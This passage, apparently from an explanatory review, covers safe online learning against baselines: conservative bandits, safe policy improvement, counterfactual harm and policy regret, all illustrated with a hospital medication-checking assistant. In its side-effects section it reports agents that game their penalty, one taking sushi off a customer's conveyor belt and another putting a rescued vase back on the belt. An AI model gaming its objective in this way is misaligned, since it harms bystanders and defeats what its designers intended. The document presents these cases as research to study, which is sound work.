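Müller and colleagues were thinking of games such as rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. A standard learning algorithm would learn to play paper against that opponent, but could lose an amount of order √T to a stronger one. With the even mixture as the baseline, δ is one third, and the new algorithm can exploit the weak opponent while risking only a constant expected loss.

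The condition is harder to meet in medicine. With 10 drugs and δ at 1%, the baseline has to give at least 9% of patients something other than its preferred drug. A randomised trial does this, but a standard of care that prescribes one drug for everybody does not. If the standard uses three of the ten drugs, the hospital can run the algorithm on those three, but it will learn nothing about the other seven.

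The bound also grows quickly as δ shrinks. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) reduced this dependence from 1/δ to 1/√δ, which lowers the bound about tenfold when δ is 1%. The new bound matches a lower bound from Müller and colleagues up to logarithmic factors, so little further improvement is possible.

Prudent-Banker also handles late feedback. Before outcomes arrive, the learner may have done unrecorded harm, and the baseline may look better or worse than it is. The algorithm therefore requires a larger lead over the baseline before it raises α, and the extra margin depends on D, the sum of all the delays. Regret to the baseline then grows only with log D, but regret to the best action gains a term of order √(D/δ). If every outcome arrives 100 patients late, D over 10,000 patients is a million and √D is 1,000, ten times √T, so the delay matters far more than the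 number of patients.

### A running budget

Many organisations would accept a percentage loss instead of a constant one. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. Their constraint requires the total reward after every step to be at least 90% of what the default action would have earned. The algorithm keeps a running budget:

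$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left( \text{reward}_s - 0.9 \times \text{default reward}_s \right)$$

The company meets the constraint as long as Z never falls below zero. Because the permitted shortfall grows with every step, Lattimore's result does not rule out learning.

The budget starts at zero, so the company has to play the default first. A crude method plays it until the budget can cover the worst regret that a standard learner might incur, and only then starts learning. If the default is worth 0.5 per step, this multiplies the regret bound by about 20. Wu and colleagues designed a smoother method, Conservative UCB. At each step, a standard bandit algorithm proposes the action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. Conservative UCB then uses pessimistic estimates to calculate what the budget would be after that action. If the budget would be at least zero, it takes the action. Otherwise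 it plays the default, which refills the budget. With this method, the constraint adds a separate term to the regret bound instead of multiplying it, and Wu and colleagues proved that a term of this kind is unavoidable.

However, the budget never expires. A default step worth 0.5 adds 0.05 to it, so 1,000 default steps build up a budget of 50. A worthless step uses 0.45, so the learner can then take 111 worthless steps in a row without breaking the rule. The total is then 500, just above the floor of 499.95. For a website, that is a bad hour. But if each step were a patient, the rule would allow 111 people in a row to get a useless treatment because earlier patients had done well.

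*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by applying the floor to each episode separately. If an episode has 10 steps, the default earns 5 and a 90% floor is 4.5. The learner can then take only one worthless step per episode, however well it did in earlier ones, so 111 worthless steps would take at least 111 episodes.

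The learner can no longer use surplus reward from earlier episodes to offset a later shortfall. Instead, the StepMix algorithm computes an optimistic policy for each episode and a pessimistic estimate of that policy's expected reward. If the estimate is below the floor, StepMix mixes in enough of the baseline policy to raise it to the floor. With high probability, every episode's policy meets the floor in expected reward, though an unlucky episode can still end below it. The constraint again adds only a separate term to the regret, but this term grows with the inverse square of the permitted shortfall, so halving the permitted shortfall quadruples it.

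### When actions have lasting effects

It would be more reassuring to guarantee that the reward actually received never falls below the floor. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can guarantee this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and its actions affect the situations that follow, because even the best possible policy can get a low reward by chance. Suppose the best drug cures 90% of patients and the standard one cures 80%. If the two outcomes are independent, there is an 8% chance that the best drug fails on the first patient where the standard one would have worked. A hospital that already knew which drug was better would then have broken the rule at the first step. Allowing for luck requires extra slack of order √t after t steps, so the rule loosens over time.

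The floor is harder to meet when actions have lasting effects. A new drug may look fine today but damage the patient's kidneys, so that even the standard treatment works badly tomorrow. An action can therefore be safe for one step and still leave the learner unable to meet the floor later. Returning to the baseline may not refill the budget either, because the baseline now starts from a state it would never have reached.

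Garcelon and colleagues settled on a weaker condition that an algorithm can check. The average reward expected from the sequence of policies the learner has actually used must be at least a fixed fraction of the average expected if the baseline had been used from the beginning. The comparison therefore includes damage that the learner has done to its own later prospects. Their algorithm estimates both averages from a model of the environment and plays the baseline whenever a new policy might break the condition. It assumes that any policy can eventually get from any situation to any other, which excludes traps.

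*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* describes a method that checks every action before taking it, using a separate measure of cost. The method adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows a trusted conservative policy. If the sum reaches the safety budget, the agent follows the conservative policy immediately. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the conservative policy is itself safe under every model of the environment that was plausible at the start.

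### Choosing a better policy from old records

A hospital may prefer to settle on a new policy before anyone uses it, from records of how the current one performed. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from an estimated model of how the environment responds to each action, with a limit on the model's error in each situation. Every model within those limits belongs to a set Ξ. If ρ(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π when model ξ is true, and π_B is the baseline, they choose the policy that solves

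$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} \; \big( \rho(\pi, \xi) - \rho(\pi_B, \xi) \big)$$

This policy has the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline. That improvement cannot be negative, because the baseline is one of the candidates and its improvement over itself is zero under every model. So if the true model is in Ξ, the chosen policy does at least as well as the baseline.

The usual test is much stricter because it requires the new policy's worst-case return across the plausible models to be at least the baseline's best-case return. Suppose there are two plausible models, and the baseline would earn 50 under the first and 70 under the second, while a new policy would earn 55 and 75. The new policy is better by 5 under either model, but it fails the usual test because 55 is less than 70. The baseline itself also fails, because 50 is less than 70. Petrik and colleagues' formula compares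 both policies under the same model each time, which gives the guaranteed improvement of 5.

The solution may have to be random. In one of their examples, a first option improves on the baseline by 1 under one model and by nothing under the other, and a second option does the reverse. Neither option alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an average improvement of 0.5 under either model.

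Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Petrik and colleagues therefore use an approximation that assumes the baseline's effects are known exactly. This is often reasonable because the data usually come from running the baseline. The resulting policy can depart from the baseline where the data are good and follow it elsewhere, whereas simpler methods accept or reject a new policy as a whole.

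The guarantee's usefulness depends on Ξ. If the error limits are very wide, the baseline may be the only safe choice, in which case the hospital gains nothing. If they are too narrow, perhaps because the patients have changed since the records were made, the true model may lie outside the set and the new policy may do worse than the one it replaced.

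## How does the choice of panel hide or expose risk?

The criterion allows the AI a total loss of up to the best member's loss plus the regret bound, so any loss that every member incurs raises the limit by the same amount. Suppose the hospital learns that two common drugs interact dangerously, and that the pharmacist, the rulebook, the older program and the new assistant all approved the 8 orders out of 1,000 that combined them. Each error count rises by 8, to 20, 28, 23 and 22 respectively. The limit also rises, from 17 to 25, so the assistant's regret is still 2 and it passes by the same margin as before. An assistant that caught the interaction could make 25 errors on the other orders and still pass, although the rulebook, the worst member of the panel, made only 20 on those.

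An absolute limit on errors could reveal the problem, and so could a better panel. If the hospital adds a second pharmacist who knows about the interaction and makes 13 errors in all, the limit falls to 18 and the assistant fails. Adding a member can never make the panel's best score worse, because the existing members remain on it. It also makes learning only slightly harder, since going from three checkers to four raises Hedge's bound over 1,000 orders from 23 errors to 26. These are reasons to add more checkers, but they concern only the loss that the hospital measures.

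### When the best scorer is the most dangerous

Suppose the vendor updates the older program, and the hospital starts to count delay as well as errors against each checker. The audit looks only at the charts of patients who are still on the ward, so it misses patients who died. The updated program approves a lethal dose about once in 5,000 orders, and the audit counts none of these approvals.

| Checker | Counted errors per 1,000 orders | Delay charge | Total loss | Uncounted lethal doses per 100,000 orders |
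|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 12 | 10 | 22 | 0 |
| Rulebook | 20 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| Updated program | 8 | 0 | 8 | 20 |

Adding the program to the panel lowers the limit from 27 to 13, and an assistant that copied the pharmacist on every order would then fail.

A learning assistant will increasingly copy the program. If the hospital runs Hedge on these three checkers, tuned for 100,000 orders, the assistant's chance of copying the program is about 67% by the 10,000th order and 99.8% by the 50,000th. Over the whole run, it would approve about 18 lethal doses on average. With only the pharmacist and the rulebook on the panel, it would approve none. Making the pharmacist the baseline policy does not solve this, because Phased Aggression uses the same tally to decide when to rely more on another checker.

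The obvious remedy is to count the lethal doses, but they are rare. A trial of 1,000 orders has an 82% chance of containing none, and the hospital would need about 15,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Each lethal dose would also have to count as more than 70 ordinary errors before the pharmacist became the best member of the panel, because the program leads the pharmacist by 14 points per 1,000 orders and approves only 0.2 lethal doses among them.

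### Separate scores for speed and harm

To avoid choosing such a weight, the hospital could keep two scores and require the assistant to come close to the best checker on each. The program is best on delay and the pharmacist is best on lethal doses, but there may be no policy that matches both. If the assistant splits 100,000 orders evenly between them, it incurs 500 points of delay and approves 10 lethal doses. Sending more orders to the pharmacist saves lives but adds delay. With any split, at least one shortfall grows in proportion to the number of orders, so no split gives sublinear regret on both scores. Every existing checker would also fail this standard over a long enough run.

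A more modest standard would cap the average harm and compare the assistant with the best fixed policy, or fixed mixture of policies, that would have stayed under the cap. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that in general no learner can guarantee even this. Their counterexample is a small game that could describe two ways to check orders:

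| | Calm step | Risky step |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Slow check | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

The average penalty must not exceed zero in the long run. If half the steps turn out to be risky, the penalties from using the fast check every time would have cancelled out, so the learner could have done that and earned an average of 1.

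An opponent can prevent this. It begins with a run of risky steps, which lasts until the learner has used the fast check on no more than three quarters of all steps so far. The learner has to slow down at some point, since otherwise the risky run never ends and the average penalty stays above zero. The opponent then supplies as many calm steps as there were risky ones in that run, and starts again. At the end of each cycle, half the steps have been risky, so constant fast checking would have been within the rules. But the learner slowed down because it could not know that calm steps were coming, so it has used the fast check on at most seven eighths of the steps, and its average reward is at most 7/8.

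Mannor and colleagues also worked out what reward a learner can guarantee. The best permitted reward in hindsight depends on the share of risky steps, and the learner can attain the highest convex curve that never rises above the graph of that reward. With a single constraint, no higher curve is attainable. In this game the curve is a straight line from 1, when no steps are risky, to 0, when all are. When half the steps are risky, the learner can therefore guarantee 0.5, while the best permitted reward in hindsight is 1.

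The difficulty disappears if the penalty depends only on what the learner does, or only on what the opponent does. A cap on pharmacists' working hours avoids it because the hours depend only on which checker the assistant uses. Lethal doses depend on both the order and the checker, so the theorem applies to a cap on them. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) weakens the comparison instead. Its benchmark policy must stay within the budget over every window of K steps, which excludes constant fast checking because it would break the budget during a long risky run.

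### Choosing the best policy in each situation

All these benchmarks hold one policy, or one mixture, fixed for the whole run. A panel can support a more demanding comparison, with the best policy in each state, meaning each situation the AI can be in. Suppose a patient arrives with an infection and, once it is cured, develops a blood clot. One reference policy always gives an antibiotic and the other always gives an anticoagulant. Curing each problem earns 1, and the wrong drug earns nothing and leaves the patient as they were. The value of a policy in a state is the total reward it can expect from there on:

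| State | Value of always giving the antibiotic | Value of always giving the anticoagulant |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | 1 | 0 |
| Clot | 0 | 1 |

Neither policy earns more than 1. Max-following, which follows whichever policy has the higher value in each state, gives the antibiotic first and the anticoagulant second, and earns 2. The gap can be much larger. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (Hussing, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each of two policies earns at most 2, however long the episode, while max-following earns 1 at every step.

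Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, proved that max-following does at least as well as every member of the panel from every state. Write V_k(s) for the value of policy k in state s, and f(s) for the highest of these values. If policy 1 has the highest value in s, earns reward r there and leads to state s′, then

$$r + \mathbb{E}[f(s')] \;\ge\; r + \mathbb{E}[V_1(s')] \;=\; V_1(s) \;=\; f(s)$$

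The reward collected so far plus the highest value of any panel member from the current state therefore never falls on average, so by the end of the episode the learner has collected, on average, at least the value that the best member had at the start.

When one member is best in every state, max-following just copies that member. Cheng and colleagues therefore preferred max-aggregation, which looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest immediate reward plus f(s′). It has the same guarantee as max-following and can improve on a panel of one, but neither rule is always better than the other. The difference matters for safety because max-aggregation considers every available action, so it can take one that no member would take in that state, which max-following never does.

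Max-following, which at each step follows the panel member with the highest value, can produce a sequence of actions that no member would. Some antibiotics strengthen the effect of the anticoagulant warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. Neither reference policy ever gives both drugs, but the combined policy gives one after the other. If the score counts cures and omits bleeds, the bleeding does not lower the combined policy's score. If the score includes bleeds, the guarantee holds only when the values are accurate. The records of the two policies include no patient who received warfarin after an antibiotic, so they offer no direct data on the risk of that sequence.

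Hussing and colleagues' algorithm gets this information by experiment. It runs the combined policy for some number of steps, hands over to one member for the rest of the episode, and records what happens. They tested it on a simulated robot arm, pairing policies trained for different tasks and giving each pair a new task that combined elements of the old ones. The combined policy always did at least as well as the better member, and on some tasks it succeeded where both members failed. But in a hospital, the same procedure would mean trying untested combinations on patients.

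Small errors in the values can also eliminate the extra gain from combining panel members, even when the guarantee against each individual member still holds. In one of the paper's examples, max-following with the true values earns nearly the maximum possible reward, but an arbitrarily small error about the first state sends the learner the other way and it earns nothing. That is only slightly worse than the best single member, which also earns almost nothing.

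### Doing nothing as a reference policy

A cautious hospital might add a checker that holds every order. If 50 of the 1,000 orders are dangerous, this checker makes 950 errors. It never has the best score, so it has no effect on the limit. Inaction can be more useful as a baseline in research on side effects, the unintended changes an AI makes while pursuing a task. There, a penalty based on how far the agent's actions have moved the world from the baseline state is subtracted from the agent's reward.

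Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) how much the choice of baseline matters. They tested agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, and scored behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (best). Their distance measure, relative reachability, counts the states that have become harder to reach than from the baseline state.

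An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In one test, the agent walks through a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a customer. If the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty. This agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted fixes this, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it causes a different problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt. The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted, so the agent continues to be penalized after the rescue because the vase is intact. With several versions of the distance measure, the agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98.

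Agents did best with a stepwise baseline, passing both tests. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, the method also projects the actual and baseline states forward with the agent inactive.

Krakovna and colleagues point out that a baseline of doing nothing can still hide harm. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so a driving agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The hospital could make the same mistake through a software setting. If its ordering system releases any order that nobody has reviewed within an hour, doing nothing means approving the order, so an assistant that approves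 a lethal dose has changed nothing relative to the baseline. If unreviewed orders wait instead, all of the harm is attributed to the approval.

### Harm compared with a default

Regret adds up gains and losses across patients, so it can be small even when many individuals are worse off. The assistant made 14 errors and the pharmacist 12, so the assistant's regret is 2 regardless of how many errors they shared. If the assistant also made all 12 of the pharmacist's errors, it did worse on only 2 orders. If they shared no errors, it did worse on 14 orders and better on 12.

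Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed a measure that does not let one patient's gain cancel another's loss. It compares each person's outcome with what they would have had under a default action. If U is how good an outcome is for the person, then

$$\text{expected harm} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big]$$

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so if regret measures only survival, they have equal regret against any panel. Compared with no treatment, however, treatment 1 harms nobody, while half the patients treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

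The default has the same role here as the panel has in regret, and changing it changes the verdict. If the two treatments' effects are independent of each other, the expected harms are:

| Default | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

Once a hospital makes treatment 2 its standard of care, a doctor who gives it causes no harm by definition, while a doctor who gives the gentler treatment causes harm. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, but they argue that the context usually implies which default to use. For example, a question about a drug's side effects suggests a comparison with no drug, and one about negligence suggests a comparison with what the guidelines required.

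People can also disagree in good faith about the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hospital whose image-reading system is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour. The family says a human would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. Beckers and colleagues, who measure harm against a default level of utility, regard such disputes as disagreements about the default and think a definition of harm should allow for them. A regret bound on total errors would accept the system despite the missed tumour, because it makes fewer errors overall than the doctors.

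Using the human expert as the default brings back the problem of shared flaws. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses a support system with the same expert working alone, and aims to keep average harm below a chosen limit. Under its definition, harm can occur only in cases the expert would have got right alone. For the hospital's pharmacist, this excludes the 12 errors and every order with an unknown drug interaction.

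Richens and colleagues proved that an ordinary loss function, even with suitable weights, cannot reliably do the same job. If an objective depends only on the situation, the action and the actual outcome, then under mild conditions there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising that objective selects a needlessly harmful action, even if the system retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another one is at least as good on average and causes less harm. The losses in a standard regret bound are objectives of this type. Richens and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the expected harm from the utility. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90% and reduce the benefit by only 2%.

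Accepting a lower total outcome to reduce harm is not always worthwhile, but it can be. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an invented example with four patients and two rounds of treatment. Surgery in both rounds yields a total outcome of 30, but in half of all cases it leaves patients worse off than medication would. Switching to medication in the second round lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate.

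The weakness of these measures is that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. The medication checkers avoid this problem because each one evaluates every order, so the hospital can count the orders on which the assistant did worse. For treatments, even a perfect randomised trial shows only how outcomes are distributed in each group. Suppose a new treatment is better by 1 point on average and outcomes under both treatments have a standard deviation of 2. The formula in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* then implies that the new treatment harms 36% of patients if a patient's two possible outcomes are uncorrelated, and 13% if their correlation is 0.9. The trial data would look the same in both cases, so the paper recommends trying a range of correlations.

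Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise an objection that would apply even with perfect knowledge. They rank six outcomes for a tuberculosis patient from 1, death, to 6, a full cure without side effects, and imagine three options:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
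| Weak antibiotics | 6 for one sixth of patients, 3 for the rest |

Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A hospital that checks each new treatment against its current standard could therefore adopt strong antibiotics and then replace them with weak ones, even though at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

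Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which always gives a consistent ranking and requires no guesses about individual patients. In their example, all three options have an average rank of 3.5. But the two treatments with 80% survival also have equal average utility, so this comparison gives a doctor no reason to avoid the one that kills people who would have recovered.

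## What if the AI's actions change what it faces next?

Suppose doctors come to rely on the new assistant and enter their orders less carefully. Over the next 1,000 orders the assistant makes 26 errors, and the pharmacist, who checks the same orders, makes 24. The assistant's regret is 2, as it was in the first trial, so it passes. But if the pharmacist had been the only checker, the doctors would have stayed careful and the pharmacist would have made 12 errors. Measured against those 12 errors, the assistant's regret is 14, so it fails.

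The first figure is the external regret, which compares the AI with the reference policies on the situations the AI actually met. The second is the policy regret, which compares it with what would have happened if a reference policy had acted from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret by letting the loss f_t at step t depend on every action so far. If the AI's actions are x₁, x₂ and so on, and y is an action that a reference policy takes every time, then

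$$\text{external regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) \;-\; \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,y)$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) \;-\; \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

In the hospital, y could be "use the pharmacist's verdict". External regret is calculated as if the pharmacist stepped in for one order at a time, always after a history that the assistant produced. Nobody could be in that position, because the doctors would have to keep reacting to the assistant while the pharmacist made the decisions without their knowledge. If the AI's surroundings don't react to it, the two formulas give the same answer.

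### Tit-for-tat

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two can differ. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. In any single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Suppose an AI plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the AI's previous move.

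| AI's policy | AI's earnings | Earnings of the opposite policy against the same moves | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 3 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 0 |

The defector earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 104. If the opponent had still defected 99 times, cooperating throughout would have earned only 3, so the defector has no external regret. But the opponent would have responded differently to cooperation, and cooperating from the start would have earned 300, which is 196 more than the defector earned. External regret also penalises the cooperator for not exploiting an opponent who would have retaliated.

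Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, describe two players who both keep their external regret low and end up defecting. Each earns 0.2 per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6.

*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2003) is an early paper on this problem. Its algorithm follows one policy for a whole phase and scores that policy only on the rewards received while following it. Each time the algorithm returns to a policy, the phase is one round longer than that policy's last one.

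Short trials against tit-for-tat misleadingly favour defection. Switching from cooperation to defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after, while switching from defection to cooperation earns 0 and then 3 in each round after. Over three rounds, defection averages 2.33 and cooperation averages 2. Over four rounds, cooperation is ahead by 2.25 to 2, and its lead grows with each further round.

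De Farias and Megiddo proved that if the opponent is "flexible", the algorithm's long-run average reward is at least what the best policy on the panel would have earned alone. An opponent is flexible if the average reward from following a policy settles at a level that doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Tit-for-tat is flexible because, after a defection, it cooperates again the round after the AI does.

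### An opponent that never forgets

Without a condition of this kind, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved this with an adversary that knows the algorithm and picks an action that the algorithm takes first with some nonzero probability p. If the algorithm takes that action first, every later step has a loss of 1, whatever the algorithm does. Otherwise, every later step has a loss of 0.

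The algorithm's expected loss is p(T − 1), while a reference policy that always took some other action would have lost nothing. With three checkers, the algorithm chooses at least one of them first with probability 1/3 or more, so its expected policy regret over 1,000 orders is at least 333. Full information does not help, because the algorithm learns about the punishment only when it is too late to avoid it. External regret is zero throughout, because after the first step every option has the same loss.

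An AI's actions can change what it faces next even when its environment isn't hostile. For example, doctors who stop double-checking doses in the assistant's first week might never start again. Such a lasting change is a trap, and avoiding traps may require a mentor.

### Playing in batches

Learning becomes possible if past actions eventually stop affecting the loss. An adversary has a memory of m if the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed how to adapt any ordinary bandit algorithm to such an adversary. The algorithm picks an action, the learner repeats it for a batch of τ steps, and the algorithm then receives the batch's average loss as if it were the loss from a single step. A hospital could do this by keeping one checker on duty for, say, 100 orders in a row before judging the results.

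If R(J) is the original algorithm's external regret bound over J steps, then with batches longer than m

$$\text{policy regret} \;\le\; \tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by τ because each batch lasts τ steps. The second covers the first m steps of every batch, when the adversary is still reacting to the previous batch's action. After those steps, its memory contains only the current action, so the loss is the same as if the learner had taken that action all along. The last term covers an unfinished batch at the end.

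Short batches waste many steps on transitions, but long ones leave few batches to learn from. If R(J) is √J, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order T^(2/3). With a million steps, a memory of 1 and batches of 100 steps, the first two terms of the bound are 10,000 each, so the bound is about 2% of the steps. An external regret of √T would be 0.1% of the steps.

With realistic constants the bound is weaker. Arora, Dekel and Tewari apply the method to EXP3, a simpler relative of EXP4. For three checkers and doctors who remember only the last order, their bound over a million orders is about 57,000 extra errors, or 5.7%. If doctors remember the last 50 orders, the batches used for that figure are too short for the bound to apply. A hospital that knew how many orders doctors remember could use batches of about 760 orders, but the formula would still allow extra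 errors on about 20% of orders.

Under bandit feedback, no algorithm can guarantee regret much lower than T^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved this in *Bandits with Switching Costs* for a very simple kind of memory, in which every change of action adds 1 to the loss. In their construction, the losses of all actions rise and fall together, but one action is always slightly better than the rest. The learner sees only one loss at a time, so it can't tell whether a low loss is due to the action or the timing unless it switches often, and each switch adds to its loss. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate, which for a fixed number of actions is (T/log T)^(2/3) up to a constant. Gan's algorithm does slightly better than simple batching, partly by giving more weight to the losses just before and after a switch, which are the most informative for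 comparing two actions.

With full information, switching costs leave regret at order √T, but other kinds of memory can make it worse. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that, even with full information, an adversary with bounded memory can force regret of about T^(2/3) if losses may drift. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) proved the same rate for bounded losses and one-step memory. In its construction, the loss from an action arrives one step late, so a learner who sees the loss of every current option still learns nothing about what a different previous action would have led to. Likewise, the hospital's audit shows how each checker would have judged today's order, but not what today's order would have looked like if another checker had been on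 duty yesterday.

This lower bound concerns how fast regret grows. For a million steps, Feng and Loh prove only that a regret of about 1 is unavoidable, so particular cases may be much easier than the upper bounds suggest.

COMPASS-Hedge relies on controlled adaptivity, a limit on the environment's reactions. This limit avoids the impossibility result in a different way, because it allows unlimited memory. Hu and colleagues note that an environment with switching costs may violate the limit, even though its memory is only one step long.

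### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Policy regret may sound like the stricter test, but the cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma passed it and failed the external one. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, went further and argued that sometimes no sequence of actions can do well on both. In a slightly modified version of their example, there are two actions and the reward depends on the last three choices:

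- Taking the same action for a third time running earns 0.5.
- Changing after two identical actions earns 0.9.
- If the previous two actions differed, any action earns 0.

A player who never changes earns about 500 over 1,000 steps and has no policy regret. At each step, however, the other action would have earned 0.9, so the external regret is about 400. A player who alternates earns almost nothing and has a policy regret of about 500, but almost no external regret, since neither action would have earned anything after that history. In the paper's version, a change earns 1 instead of 0.9, so a player who takes each action twice in a row averages 0.5 and has no regret of either kind. With 0.9, every change lowers the player's total earnings in the long run, so a player with low policy regret can change only rarely and therefore has large external regret.

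Arora, Dinitz and colleagues thought such conflicts might not arise in practice, where the other side usually pursues its own interests. They proved that if both players in a game use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if altering a few of the other player's recent moves hardly changes its behaviour. Hedge and EXP3 are stable, but tit-for-tat is not, because one altered move reverses its reply.

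This is less reassuring than it sounds, because their definition of policy regret replaces only the AI's last m moves. For Hedge and EXP3, the result requires m to be small compared with √T, which means far fewer than 100 moves over 10,000 orders. If doctors form a habit gradually over thousands of orders, replacing the last few dozen moves would not undo it, and most of the damage would not appear in the regret.

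Liu and colleagues also object that the reference policies in this work are single fixed actions. They propose a measure whose reference policies can react to events, as a pharmacist would. Bounding the opponent's memory is then no longer enough for learning, because players can use their own moves to carry information from one round to the next. For example, an opponent might defect whenever either player defected in the previous round. It looks back only one round, but after a single defection by the AI it will defect for ever, because each of its defections triggers the next.

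Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of older events on each player's choices shrinks exponentially. Strict tit-for-tat violates this condition because its next move depends entirely on the opponent's last one, but a version that sometimes moves at random can satisfy it. They also require the reference policy to change slowly. Sublinear regret is possible under these conditions, though one of their methods needs a subroutine that solves hard optimisation problems, and another requires the opponent to change slowly as well.

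### Games with hidden information

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies games in which neither player sees the full state. A company defending its network, for instance, sees some of the traffic but not which machines an intruder controls. The game runs in episodes, and the opponent's behaviour in each one depends on the learner's last m policies. Arora's algorithm has policy regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that this rate is the best possible.

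The algorithm estimates one model of the world and another of how the opponent responds. It then chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable models consistent with the data, and keeps that policy for an epoch. The first epoch lasts up to 2 episodes, the next up to 4, then 8 and so on. The algorithm discards the first m − 1 episodes of each epoch, while the opponent adjusts. It also ends an epoch early if the results contradict the model, since otherwise it could stay with a bad policy for a large share of the run.

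The rate is better than T^(2/3) because the assumptions are much stronger:

- The opponent has a bounded memory and follows a reaction rule that never changes.
- Small changes in the learner's policy produce only small changes in the opponent's response.
- What the learner observes over a few steps is enough to distinguish one possible world from another.
- The true world and the true reaction rule are among the models the learner considers.

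An extension covers memories that fade geometrically. But an attacker who switches methods as soon as a filter becomes slightly stricter violates the second assumption, and one who invents a new method may violate the fourth.

### Which comparison to use

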